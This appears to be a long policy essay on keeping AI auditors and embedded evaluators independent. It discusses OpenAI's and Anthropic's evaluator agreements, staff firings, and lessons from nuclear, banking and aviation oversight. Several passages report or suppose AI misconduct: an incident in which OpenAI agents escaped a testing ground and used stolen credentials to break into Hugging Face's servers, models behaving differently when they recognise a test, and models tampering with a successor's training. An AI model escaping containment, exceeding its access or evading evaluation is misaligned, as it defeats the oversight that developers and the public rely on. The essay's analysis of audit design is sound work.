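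Suppose each team makes 50 predictions and gets ten wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have about two in common. If they have six in common, the correlation is 0.5, and chance alone would produce an overlap that large only about once in 500 exercises. Some results surprise everyone, though, so someone outside the field should make predictions too. If the outsider is wrong about the same six tests, those tests were probably hard to predict. The exercise needs few resources and would start to provide the measurements of r that the field lacks, but it can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test.

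Lists of risks can help with that problem. Before candidates for an audit read the developer's safety policy, the person appointing them can ask each one to name ten ways the model could cause serious harm. They should also say what evidence would convince them each danger was real, and what result would lead them to advise against release. Two people may both list cyberattacks and still disagree about whether a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts is safe enough.

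Suppose the developer's policy covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that does AI research by itself. One candidate auditor lists those dangers and several variations on them. Another leaves out AI research but adds a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager, a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants, and errors in summaries of medical records. The second list differs more from the developer's, but the second candidate may be worse at testing for biological weapons. The client might need both candidates, or might hire the first and require tests from the second list.

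Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, rather than verification organisations, to set the criteria for which risks warrant regulation, partly to guard against ideological capture. That would stop a small community from imposing its priorities on everyone, but lawmakers also overlook risks and can be slow to notice new ones, as the New York hiring law suggests. A reasonable compromise is for a public body to set a minimum list of risks to test and for the auditor to add to it. The contract could reserve perhaps a fifth of the testing time for these additions, because otherwise the auditor's different view of risk may have no effect on the audit.

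Training in another safety field is also a good sign. CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, described a workshop on outside AI evaluation at which one speaker said that the AI community lacked cybersecurity's history of careful software engineering. She estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. A team of machine learning researchers might miss such problems. For example, they might test whether a clever prompt can make the model misbehave without checking who can change the code around it.

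The Dutch survey gives another reason to value such people. A strong professional identity seemed to protect supervisors who also identified with the financial sector. AI evaluation is too new to have much of a professional identity, and some evaluators may feel they share a cause with the developer's safety staff. Someone who spent ten years investigating air accidents or checking drug trials already has professional standards and colleagues outside AI whose respect matters to them, so they probably find it easier to disappoint people in AI.

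But a CV can make this difference look larger than it is. A former accident investigator who has worked in AI for eight years may now think like their colleagues, and a newcomer may defer to famous researchers. The person appointing the team can ask for an example of a test the team added, or a conclusion it changed, because of what the outsider knew. If nobody can think of one, the team may not have listened to the outsider.

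The last thing to check is the evaluator's record of published disagreement. An evaluator that has worked for a few years should have published reports explaining how its conclusions differed from those of other evaluators or the company's own staff. Disagreements about important matters, such as whether a safeguard was good enough for release, deserve the most weight. A report should count for very little if it raises 20 minor objections but agrees on everything that might delay a launch.

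An evaluator can be independent and still publish no disagreement with developers, because the developers may have been right or may have fixed the problems before the report came out. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, saw a danger in the second case. Kwak cites his description of regulators who drifted into solving problems with a bank instead of enforcing the rules. An evaluator can avoid this by recording both what it first found and what the developer later fixed. A new evaluator will have no reports to examine, but its staff may have published criticism of developers, or of each other, in earlier jobs.

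A client can also check whether an evaluator's disagreements with developers all go in the same direction. An evaluator that has sometimes found less danger than a developer claimed, and sometimes more, has probably been following the evidence. One that always finds more may have its own fixed view of risk. A client worried about a movement's influence should look for at least one report whose conclusions that movement would have disliked.

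## Keeping distance when auditors work inside the developer

An evaluator who starts out thinking differently from a developer may stop doing so after months of working in its offices. Embedded evaluators can see problems that outsiders never hear about, but they also spend their days with the people whose work they judge.

An outside evaluator who has an hour-long call with a developer's engineers every week spends about 50 hours a year with them. An embedded evaluator who talks to them for two hours a day reaches 50 hours in five weeks. If repeated contact makes auditors more lenient, as the factory audits suggest, embedding could have that effect much sooner.

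### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the most severe risks. Developers use new models internally, often long before the public can, and a model with aims of its own might tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

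Apollo's main example is the July incident at Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development than when outsiders usually test. Apollo had something to gain from this argument, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published it, but a test run after an incident can't prevent that incident.

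Evaluators can learn a good deal without working inside the developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. The weakness is that METR depended on what the companies shared. An evaluator who sits in on meetings might notice something that staff had overlooked or preferred to withhold.

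### From September's pledges to November's contracts

On 12 September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that they would get desks, badges, and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish their key findings about risks, incidents and practices without editorial control by Anthropic, and say what access it had refused them.

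Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the plan within hours. Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Ough points out that AI companies have dropped safety projects before. OpenAI created a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

Anthropic announced its first partner six days after Amodei's promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes testing models and their safeguards. It describes embedded evaluators as having access "comparable to an employee's", but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

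OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
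| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitors, is agreed only in outline |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, since the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and it should not count as an audit. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that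 Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might receive another offer has a strong financial reason not to offend the buyer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

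The limits on conversation may matter more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a list of employees Apollo's evaluators may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

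An approved list limits the friendships that evaluators can form, but it also lets the developer choose whom they get to know. The developer will presumably choose people it trusts. The evaluators could then become close to the staff most likely to defend the company and never meet an engineer who thinks the monitoring is inadequate.

**Payment.** Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and temporary workspace. Accenture's position is less clear, because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If Anthropic spent its whole share on Accenture's services, Accenture would receive about $200 million a year. Accenture could afford to lose that, since its annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, but Faculty's evaluation team, which would write the reports, might not survive the loss.

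Amodei's promise about publication covered key findings. METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed that a company can give up control of an auditor's conclusion and still decide which of the reasons for it are published.

OpenAI's contracts have similar terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affected its report. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can say so.

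This is a sensible precaution against publishing rumors, and it resembles the advice to treat a friend's remark as a lead and then ask for the records. But OpenAI also holds the records. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI neither confirms this nor provides the logs, readers will learn only that it declined to confirm something.

Transluce has accepted a more serious restriction, which prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo and others want embedded evaluators largely because of the risks from such models. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see them, but the public may have to wait until the model is released.

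Developers also want time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that this was one of the principles OpenAI published in September. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that the company broke its own safety policy. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days before they publish a flaw. An evaluator could agree to a similar limit for security flaws only, which the developer could not extend without the evaluator's consent.

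### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's approved list followed a dispute over what staff may tell outsiders. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident and that Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

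OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. According to Chan, OpenAI also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she opened it by accident, through access the company had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes.

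Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, concludes that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired researchers for doing so. This may be true, but it relies on the researchers' accounts of private conversations, and OpenAI disputes those accounts. The researchers may also have broken a reasonable rule, since somebody who talks to an evaluator every day can easily mention a secret that has nothing to do with the audit.

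The dismissals can discourage other employees from talking openly to evaluators, whichever account is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Employees who are unsure will probably say as little as possible to evaluators, who then lose much of the benefit of working inside the company. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI signed up in November.

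The letter also reveals career ties. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at UK AISI before she returned to OpenAI. If Balesni had still been at OpenAI in December, Apollo's six evaluators might have judged tests that a founding colleague had helped to build. Former evaluators are useful contacts because they know what an evaluator needs, but they are also the employees most likely to be friends with the evaluators.

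A developer and an evaluator can reduce both risks by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, what the developer's staff may share. Staff should be free to answer any question within the scope of the assessment, and should have a named person to ask when they are unsure. If the developer removes one of the evaluator's contacts during the assessment or within, say, six months of the report, it should have to explain why, in confidence, to its independent board committee. The evaluator should be able to say publicly that the contact has gone.

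### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. These resident inspectors have offices at the plants and spend most working days there. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and safety checks. The plant's owner must provide the office for free, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way.

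This is close to what Altman promised, but the NRC combines it with strict limits on personal ties. The government employs, pays and appraises the inspectors, and their supervisors work in a regional office. Inspectors can't own shares in the companies they inspect and can't normally stay at one plant for more than seven years. They must avoid close social relationships with plant staff, although in a small town they may still meet them at a school or church. The NRC's rules leave inspectors free to question anyone, whereas OpenAI's approved list limits which employees an evaluator may question.

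Federal law also forbids nuclear companies from punishing workers for taking safety concerns to the NRC. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

The arrangement has not prevented every failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had taken years, and resident inspectors were on site throughout. The NRC's own review found that both the agency and the company had failed to follow up signs of the leak. The NRC then improved its inspectors' training on corrosion and its use of warnings from other plants.

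The NRC's inspector general also found that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection largely to spare its owner the cost. The officials who made that decision did not work at the plant, so working apart from a company's staff does not guarantee independence from its interests. No one can measure how much resident inspectors improve safety overall, because every operating US plant has them and there are none without them to compare.

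### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigns teams of examiners to particular large banks, and for many years they worked in the banks' offices. After the 2008 crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the examiners had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to banks, were afraid to contradict their bosses, and sought consensus so persistently that their findings lost force. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

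The three-week figure is only one person's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that a six-week pilot is too short for evaluators to start seeing matters as the developer does.

Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and lost her job about seven months later. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it had fired her for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right.

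Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014. In one conversation, after a meeting about a deal that troubled the examiners, a colleague worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering information. The examiners had legal powers to demand documents, but the colleague still worried about losing the bank's goodwill. Embedded AI evaluators have no such powers, so they are probably more tempted to keep the conversation friendly.

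The Federal Reserve had already begun moving decisions about the largest banks to a committee overseen from Washington, so that the team closest to a bank would not make the final decision. After the recordings came out, it also ordered reviews of how examiners' dissenting views reached senior officials. These reforms gave dissenters more ways to be heard but did not make them much more likely to speak up. In 2016 the Fed's inspector general reported that employees' willingness to speak up still varied between regional Reserve Banks, and even between teams at the same one, and depended heavily on their managers. In 2023 the Fed's review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which a different regional Reserve Bank supervised, found that supervisors had identified problems but acted too slowly.

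### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf since long before the 737 MAX. These employees know the aircraft well and save the agency from hiring thousands of engineers. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose these employees itself, and they dealt with the FAA mostly through the company.

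Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House of Representatives committee published a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who checked the company's work on the regulator's behalf. In it, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The survey doesn't prove that this pressure caused the crashes.

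Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the people whom a large manufacturer selects for this work and assign its own staff to advise them. A supervisor who interferes with them can be fined. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and decisions about whom to lay off first. A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not put back the bolts that held it. That was mainly a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about whether the new rules made design checks more independent.

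Embedded evaluators are better placed than these Boeing employees because their own organisations pay them. But OpenAI's pilot is weaker in one respect, because Transluce's contract gives OpenAI a say over whom Transluce sends, whereas the American law gives the regulator a say over whom Boeing selects. OpenAI can reasonably screen those people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. To prevent it from excluding a tough evaluator on a pretext, the contract should require written reasons for rejections, and the report should include the number of people OpenAI rejected.

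### Terms that keep evaluators at a distance

These cases suggest giving evaluators wide access to the company while limiting how much their comfort and careers depend on its staff. Five terms achieve most of this.

| Term | Experience elsewhere | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | NRC inspectors leave a plant after seven years | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, so rotation matters if they return |
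| Outside supervisor | The Fed moved final decisions away from the on-site team | The evaluators still work for their own organisations |
| Separate pay and appraisal | Boeing's managers could still affect the pay of those acting for the FAA | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Right to publish | The NRC publishes most inspection reports; bank examinations stay confidential | Evaluators write their own reports, subject to redactions and, for Transluce, silence on unreleased models |
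| Channel to a regulator | The FAA assigns advisers to Boeing's designated employees | Transluce can take complaints to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

A cautious starting point would be to limit an embedded AI evaluator to one year inside a developer, followed by at least a year away from it, though no study has tested these limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols, so the company has accepted the principle of time away.

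The outside supervisor should have no desk at the developer and no regular social contact with its staff. She would read the embedded team's notes each week and ask why any concern from the previous week had disappeared. She should also decide on the evaluators' raises and promotions without asking the developer how pleasant they were to work with. A small evaluation organization might struggle to spare someone, but it could agree with another that each will supervise the other's embedded team, provided neither sees the other's confidential material without the developer's permission.

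The lack of a regulator is harder to make up for. A board committee can overrule managers, but it still belongs to an organisation that gains when the company does well. The contract should therefore let evaluators report a serious, unresolved danger to a public authority without breaching confidentiality. One possible recipient is CAISI. Another is California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports of critical AI safety incidents from the public. Neither has a power equivalent to the NRC's authority to shut down a nuclear plant.

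The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is strongest on publication and pay. It rules out pay tied to findings and calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for openness about the access they receive. Transluce chairs the Forum, yet it accepted a ban on publishing results about internal models, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. It may have decided that a limited pilot was better than none, and it did disclose the restriction. But this suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power when a developer can choose someone else. The letter sets out principles, so a contract would still have to specify how long evaluators stay and who supervises them.

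*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns about developers' power over evaluators' notes. This applies to Transluce's pilot, because Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. If they store their notes there, OpenAI might be able to read a concern before they have finished investigating it, or keep the notes after the pilot ends. For security reasons, the evaluators may not be able to take raw data out of the building, but they could still keep a dated list of their concerns, without technical details, on a system that Transluce controls.

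## Choosing an audit team when most experts have ties

A contract can require rotation, separate pay and an outside supervisor, but the client still has to find people to do the audit. Six companies now need outside auditors, and many of the people who could do the technical work have worked for a developer, own its shares or know its staff. A client that rejected all of them might end up with a team that doesn't understand the system.

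### How small the pool is

No one seems to have published a count of the people who can audit a frontier developer. Figures for AI assurance as a whole make the supply look ample. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for CDT and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, cites an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK sell AI assurance and that about 80 of them specialise in it. It also cites evidence that demand for third-party assurance had lagged behind supply.

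Few of these companies could test a frontier model, though. One of the 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that an auditor who checks hiring software for bias can't easily switch to testing whether an agent can break into a network. The interviewees also thought that an audit needed technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and that one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three.

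In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes a more demanding view from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that it lacks. Taken literally, this standard is probably too strict, since an auditor can discover that a monitor was switched off without knowing how to build one. But an audit team will struggle to question the people who train models if none of its members understand how training works.

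The field is also young. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen repeats a colleague's recollection that about eight people would have come to a similar meeting ten years earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that many frontier AI experts hold shares in frontier companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would find recruiting harder if all shareholders were excluded. The claim is still plausible, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares.

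### An audit with five candidates

Suppose a developer needs an audit of the controls that stop its AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems. The auditors must test how well the latest model can hack, find out whether the monitoring software catches an agent that tries, and check that staff respond to its alarms. Five people are available:

- A researcher left the developer eight months ago. She knows which records it keeps, but she did not work on these controls and owns no shares.
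- An engineer is unusually good at drawing out a model's hacking ability. He left the developer five years ago and still holds $300,000 of its shares, which he can't sell before the audit because the company is private.
- A specialist in monitoring software is married to a man who helps run the developer's data centres. He earns a fixed salary and owns no shares.
- An accountant has audited banks for 15 years but is new to AI. He has no ties to the developer.
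- An academic who studies how to set pass thresholds applied for a job at the developer two weeks ago.

A client who wanted auditors with no ties would hire only the accountant, who could do much of the work. For example, he could compare the alarm records with the staff's replies and find that nobody had answered 11 of the alarms.

The hacking test would be harder for the accountant. The developer reports that the model completed 13 of 30 tasks, or 43%, which is below the 50% that counts as dangerous. The accountant would confirm the arithmetic and find that staff followed their written procedure. The engineer would ask how long each attempt lasted and learn that the developer stopped four of them while the model was still making progress. If the model had completed two of those four, it would have reached the threshold.

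Suppose the engineer has a 60% chance of finding a flaw like this one but, because of his shares, reports only 80% of the flaws he finds. The flaw then has a 48% chance of reaching the report. If the accountant has a 15% chance of finding it and always reports what he finds, the accountant is the better choice only if the engineer holds back more than three-quarters of his findings. These figures are invented, and they don't account for how much readers would trust a shareholder's report.

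The drawbacks of a strict rule also depend on the kind of audit. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits that Illinois will require as relatively modest, because they check whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. They do not evaluate the model's abilities or whether its safeguards are good enough. The accountant could lead most of an audit like that, but not one that depends on the hacking test.

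### Where auditors could come from

The table compares the main sources of staff. The entries are generalisations, so a client should check them against the people a firm proposes to send.

| Source | Main strength | Likely gap | Distance from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | Testing what frontier models can do | Checking a company's procedures | Often small, because they share a job market and need access |
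| Accounting firms | Checking records and controls against a standard | Knowledge of frontier models | Few personal ties, but possible consulting contracts |
| Security firms | Attacking systems and finding weaknesses | Failures specific to AI | Few personal ties, though developers may be clients |
| Universities | Research methods and statistics | Time, secure facilities and audit experience | Varies with grants, joint papers and job plans |
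| Government institutes | Handling secret information | Flexible budgets and competitive pay | No audit fees, but staff may leave for developers |
| Nuclear, aviation or medical safety | Investigating failures under commercial pressure | Knowledge of AI | Usually the greatest |

The Illinois law has already started a debate about the first two. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (Korea Times, 2026), an opinion piece by two founders of an AI assurance company, argues that large accounting firms know how to check a company against a stated framework but would struggle to fit knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluators have that knowledge, but they test models and don't certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers.

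The article calls such relationships "the one arrangement the statute forbids". That seems too strong, because the article also says the law bars a shared financial interest, and an unpaid research project may not create one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise refers to "specified conflicts of interest" rather than to every connection. The article's criticism that the law requires no licence or certificate is more convincing. Developers will have to judge for themselves whether an auditor is competent.

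Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large firm and a specialist evaluator could work together through a subcontract or as a consortium. Miles Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" might combine people from an audit firm, a security-testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and a university. The five candidates have a similar mix of skills, but four of them have ties to the developer. Combining professions fills gaps in knowledge, but the client still has to check each person for ties.

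Experts from other safety fields are the furthest removed from the AI industry. A nuclear inspector would think to ask what happens if an alarm and its backup fail together, but might not know that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought that people with assurance experience in finance or cybersecurity were best placed to adapt it to AI. One had worked with data scientists from finance, whose methods for checking banks' risk models proved useful elsewhere. People from these fields make good members of an audit team, but they can't replace its technical experts.

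### When a public body should do the audit

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They used the comparison to propose three steps for deciding whether a government should do an AI audit itself:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the risk is severe or poorly understood, if the developer's claims are hard to verify, or if the auditor must see sensitive information. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
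2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private auditors have an advantage when there are many audits to do and little of the information is secret.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence, resources, competence and access fit the first two answers.

In the example, the hacking test is critical because the possible harm is serious and hard to estimate, and the results could help an attacker. If the test also requires access to the model's internals, Stein and colleagues would have a public body, or experts it appoints, run it. They would have private auditors, under public oversight, review the alarm records and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. They think a public body might be able to handle the critical audits because there are few frontier developers.

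The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure which system works best. Government inspectors can also miss serious problems, as they did at Davis-Besse. Public bodies also have to recruit from the same pool of experts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US would need hundreds of audit staff, based on an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The industry has grown a great deal since then. More than 70% of the audit staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices, are technical specialists.

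According to Kahn, AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded, wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, which is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, a public body with 300 staff would cost about $140 million a year. This is a very rough estimate because AVERI does research rather than audits. A large government could probably afford such a body, but hiring the staff would take much longer than approving the budget.

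One compromise between a permanent public staff and auditors picked by the developer is a standby pool of accredited experts from universities and companies. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body keep such a pool, with contracts agreed in advance so that it can call on the experts quickly. The experts would keep their jobs and their ties, so the public body would need to check for conflicts of interest before each audit. A developer that can't wait for the pool to be set up could ask CAISI or UK AISI to run the most sensitive hacking tests and hire a private firm for the rest.

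### What three rules do with the five candidates

Each candidate could have one of three roles in the audit, or none if they must withdraw. The lead decides the scope, thresholds and wording, and signs the report. An assistant runs tests under the lead's direction. An adviser answers questions but doesn't see the results or make decisions.

The client could apply one of three rules. Under a disclosure-only rule, people declare their ties and keep their roles. Under a one-year bar, anyone who left the developer in the past year can only advise. A strict rule excludes anyone who has worked for the developer in the past four years, owns its shares, has a close relative on its staff or is seeking a job there. For each rule, the table gives the most senior role each person could have. The last column shows a mixed team, in which each person's role depends on their tie.

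| Candidate | Disclosure only | One-year bar | Strict rule | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who left eight months ago | Lead | Advise | Withdraw | Advise |
| Engineer with shares | Lead | Lead | Withdraw | Assist |
| Specialist with a husband at the developer | Lead | Lead | Withdraw | Assist |
| Accountant new to AI | Lead | Lead | Lead | Lead |
| Academic with a pending application | Lead | Lead | Withdraw | Withdraw |

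Under the disclosure-only rule, the academic could set the pass threshold for a company that was considering her job application. Readers would learn about the application from the report, but they couldn't know whether she would otherwise have set a stricter threshold.

More oddly, the one-year bar restricts the researcher, who has no money at stake and isn't looking for a job at the company, but lets the engineer lead the audit while he owns $300,000 of its shares. The research on career moves gives more reason to worry about future jobs than past ones, yet the bar doesn't affect the academic either. If the bar also applied for a year after the report, she would have to choose between the audit and the job.

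Brundage and colleagues propose something close to the mixed team. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees of a developer work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not as lead auditors. The audit organisation would have to justify and prominently disclose any departure from normal independence rules. Under their equity rule, the engineer could take part but not lead. Someone else should also decide how long he keeps trying to make the model hack.

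The specialist can test the monitoring as long as the audit doesn't cover her husband's work. She shouldn't lead the audit, because a damaging report could still affect his job. The academic should stay off the team while her application is open. If she withdraws it before the audit starts, she could assist, and the report should mention the application.

### How a mixed team works and how it fails

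In a mixed team, people with ties supply knowledge, and people without them decide the scope, thresholds and wording. Suppose a researcher and an engineer have ties and an accountant has none. Before testing starts, the researcher tells the accountant which records to request. The engineer lists ways to attack a network, and the accountant chooses which to test and writes down the time limit and pass threshold. The engineer then runs the tests and saves a full record of every attempt, which the accountant uses to write the findings.

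Dividing the work is hard. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred. If the engineer suggests exactly 30 tasks and the accountant accepts them all, the engineer has chosen the test. He could instead suggest 60, note how hard each one is, and let someone else choose 30.

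A more serious problem arises when the team members without ties don't understand the work well enough to check the members who have them. Suppose that after three days of testing, an engineer with ties says that more effort wouldn't raise the model's score. An accountant without ties can't tell whether this is true, so he writes that the team made "a reasonable effort" and signs off on a decision that the engineer made.

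In the earlier example, the engineer finds 60% of serious flaws and, when nobody checks him, reports 80% of those, or 48% of the total. If the accountant could understand all the engineer's records, every flaw the engineer found would reach the report, raising the share to 60%. If he could understand only half of them, the share would be 54%. If he could understand none, it would stay at 48%, but readers would probably trust the report more than it deserved because an accountant with no ties had signed it.

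Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. They say this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which research in financial auditing has linked to better results. Having to sign gives an accountant who leads the audit a reason to question the subcontractor more, but it doesn't help him understand the subcontractor's answers.

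The best remedy is to add someone who has no ties and can read the engineer's records, such as a security tester from a bank. She might not know how to get the best performance from a model, but she could recognise a promising attack and ask why the engineer stopped pursuing it. Checking an attack usually takes less skill than inventing one, so the client can choose from a much larger pool of candidates. She should share the decisions with the accountant, who could otherwise overrule her without understanding her objection.

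Groves and colleagues point out that teams that mix disciplines succeed only if members can explain their work to each other. A client can test this before signing the contract by having the engineer explain an old published evaluation to the proposed lead. The lead then has to say which choice most affected the result and what evidence would have changed the conclusion. If the lead can't answer, the team needs a different lead or another technical member.

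If the client can't find a suitable person without ties, it could add a second engineer who holds shares in a rival developer. One engineer would gain from a favourable report and the other from a harsh one, so a conclusion they both accepted would be more convincing than either's opinion alone. The two might still share assumptions common in their industry, and the developer could reasonably object to showing its secrets to a rival's shareholder. If it objects, the report should state that nobody without ties was able to check the hacking test.

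### Training and keeping more auditors

Universities are probably the quickest source of new technical staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra training for professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have the skills and could use the income. They acknowledge that the revolving door is a problem here too, since a doctoral student may be more eager than anyone for a job at a developer. Training grants could require recipients to agree not to join a developer for a year after auditing it.

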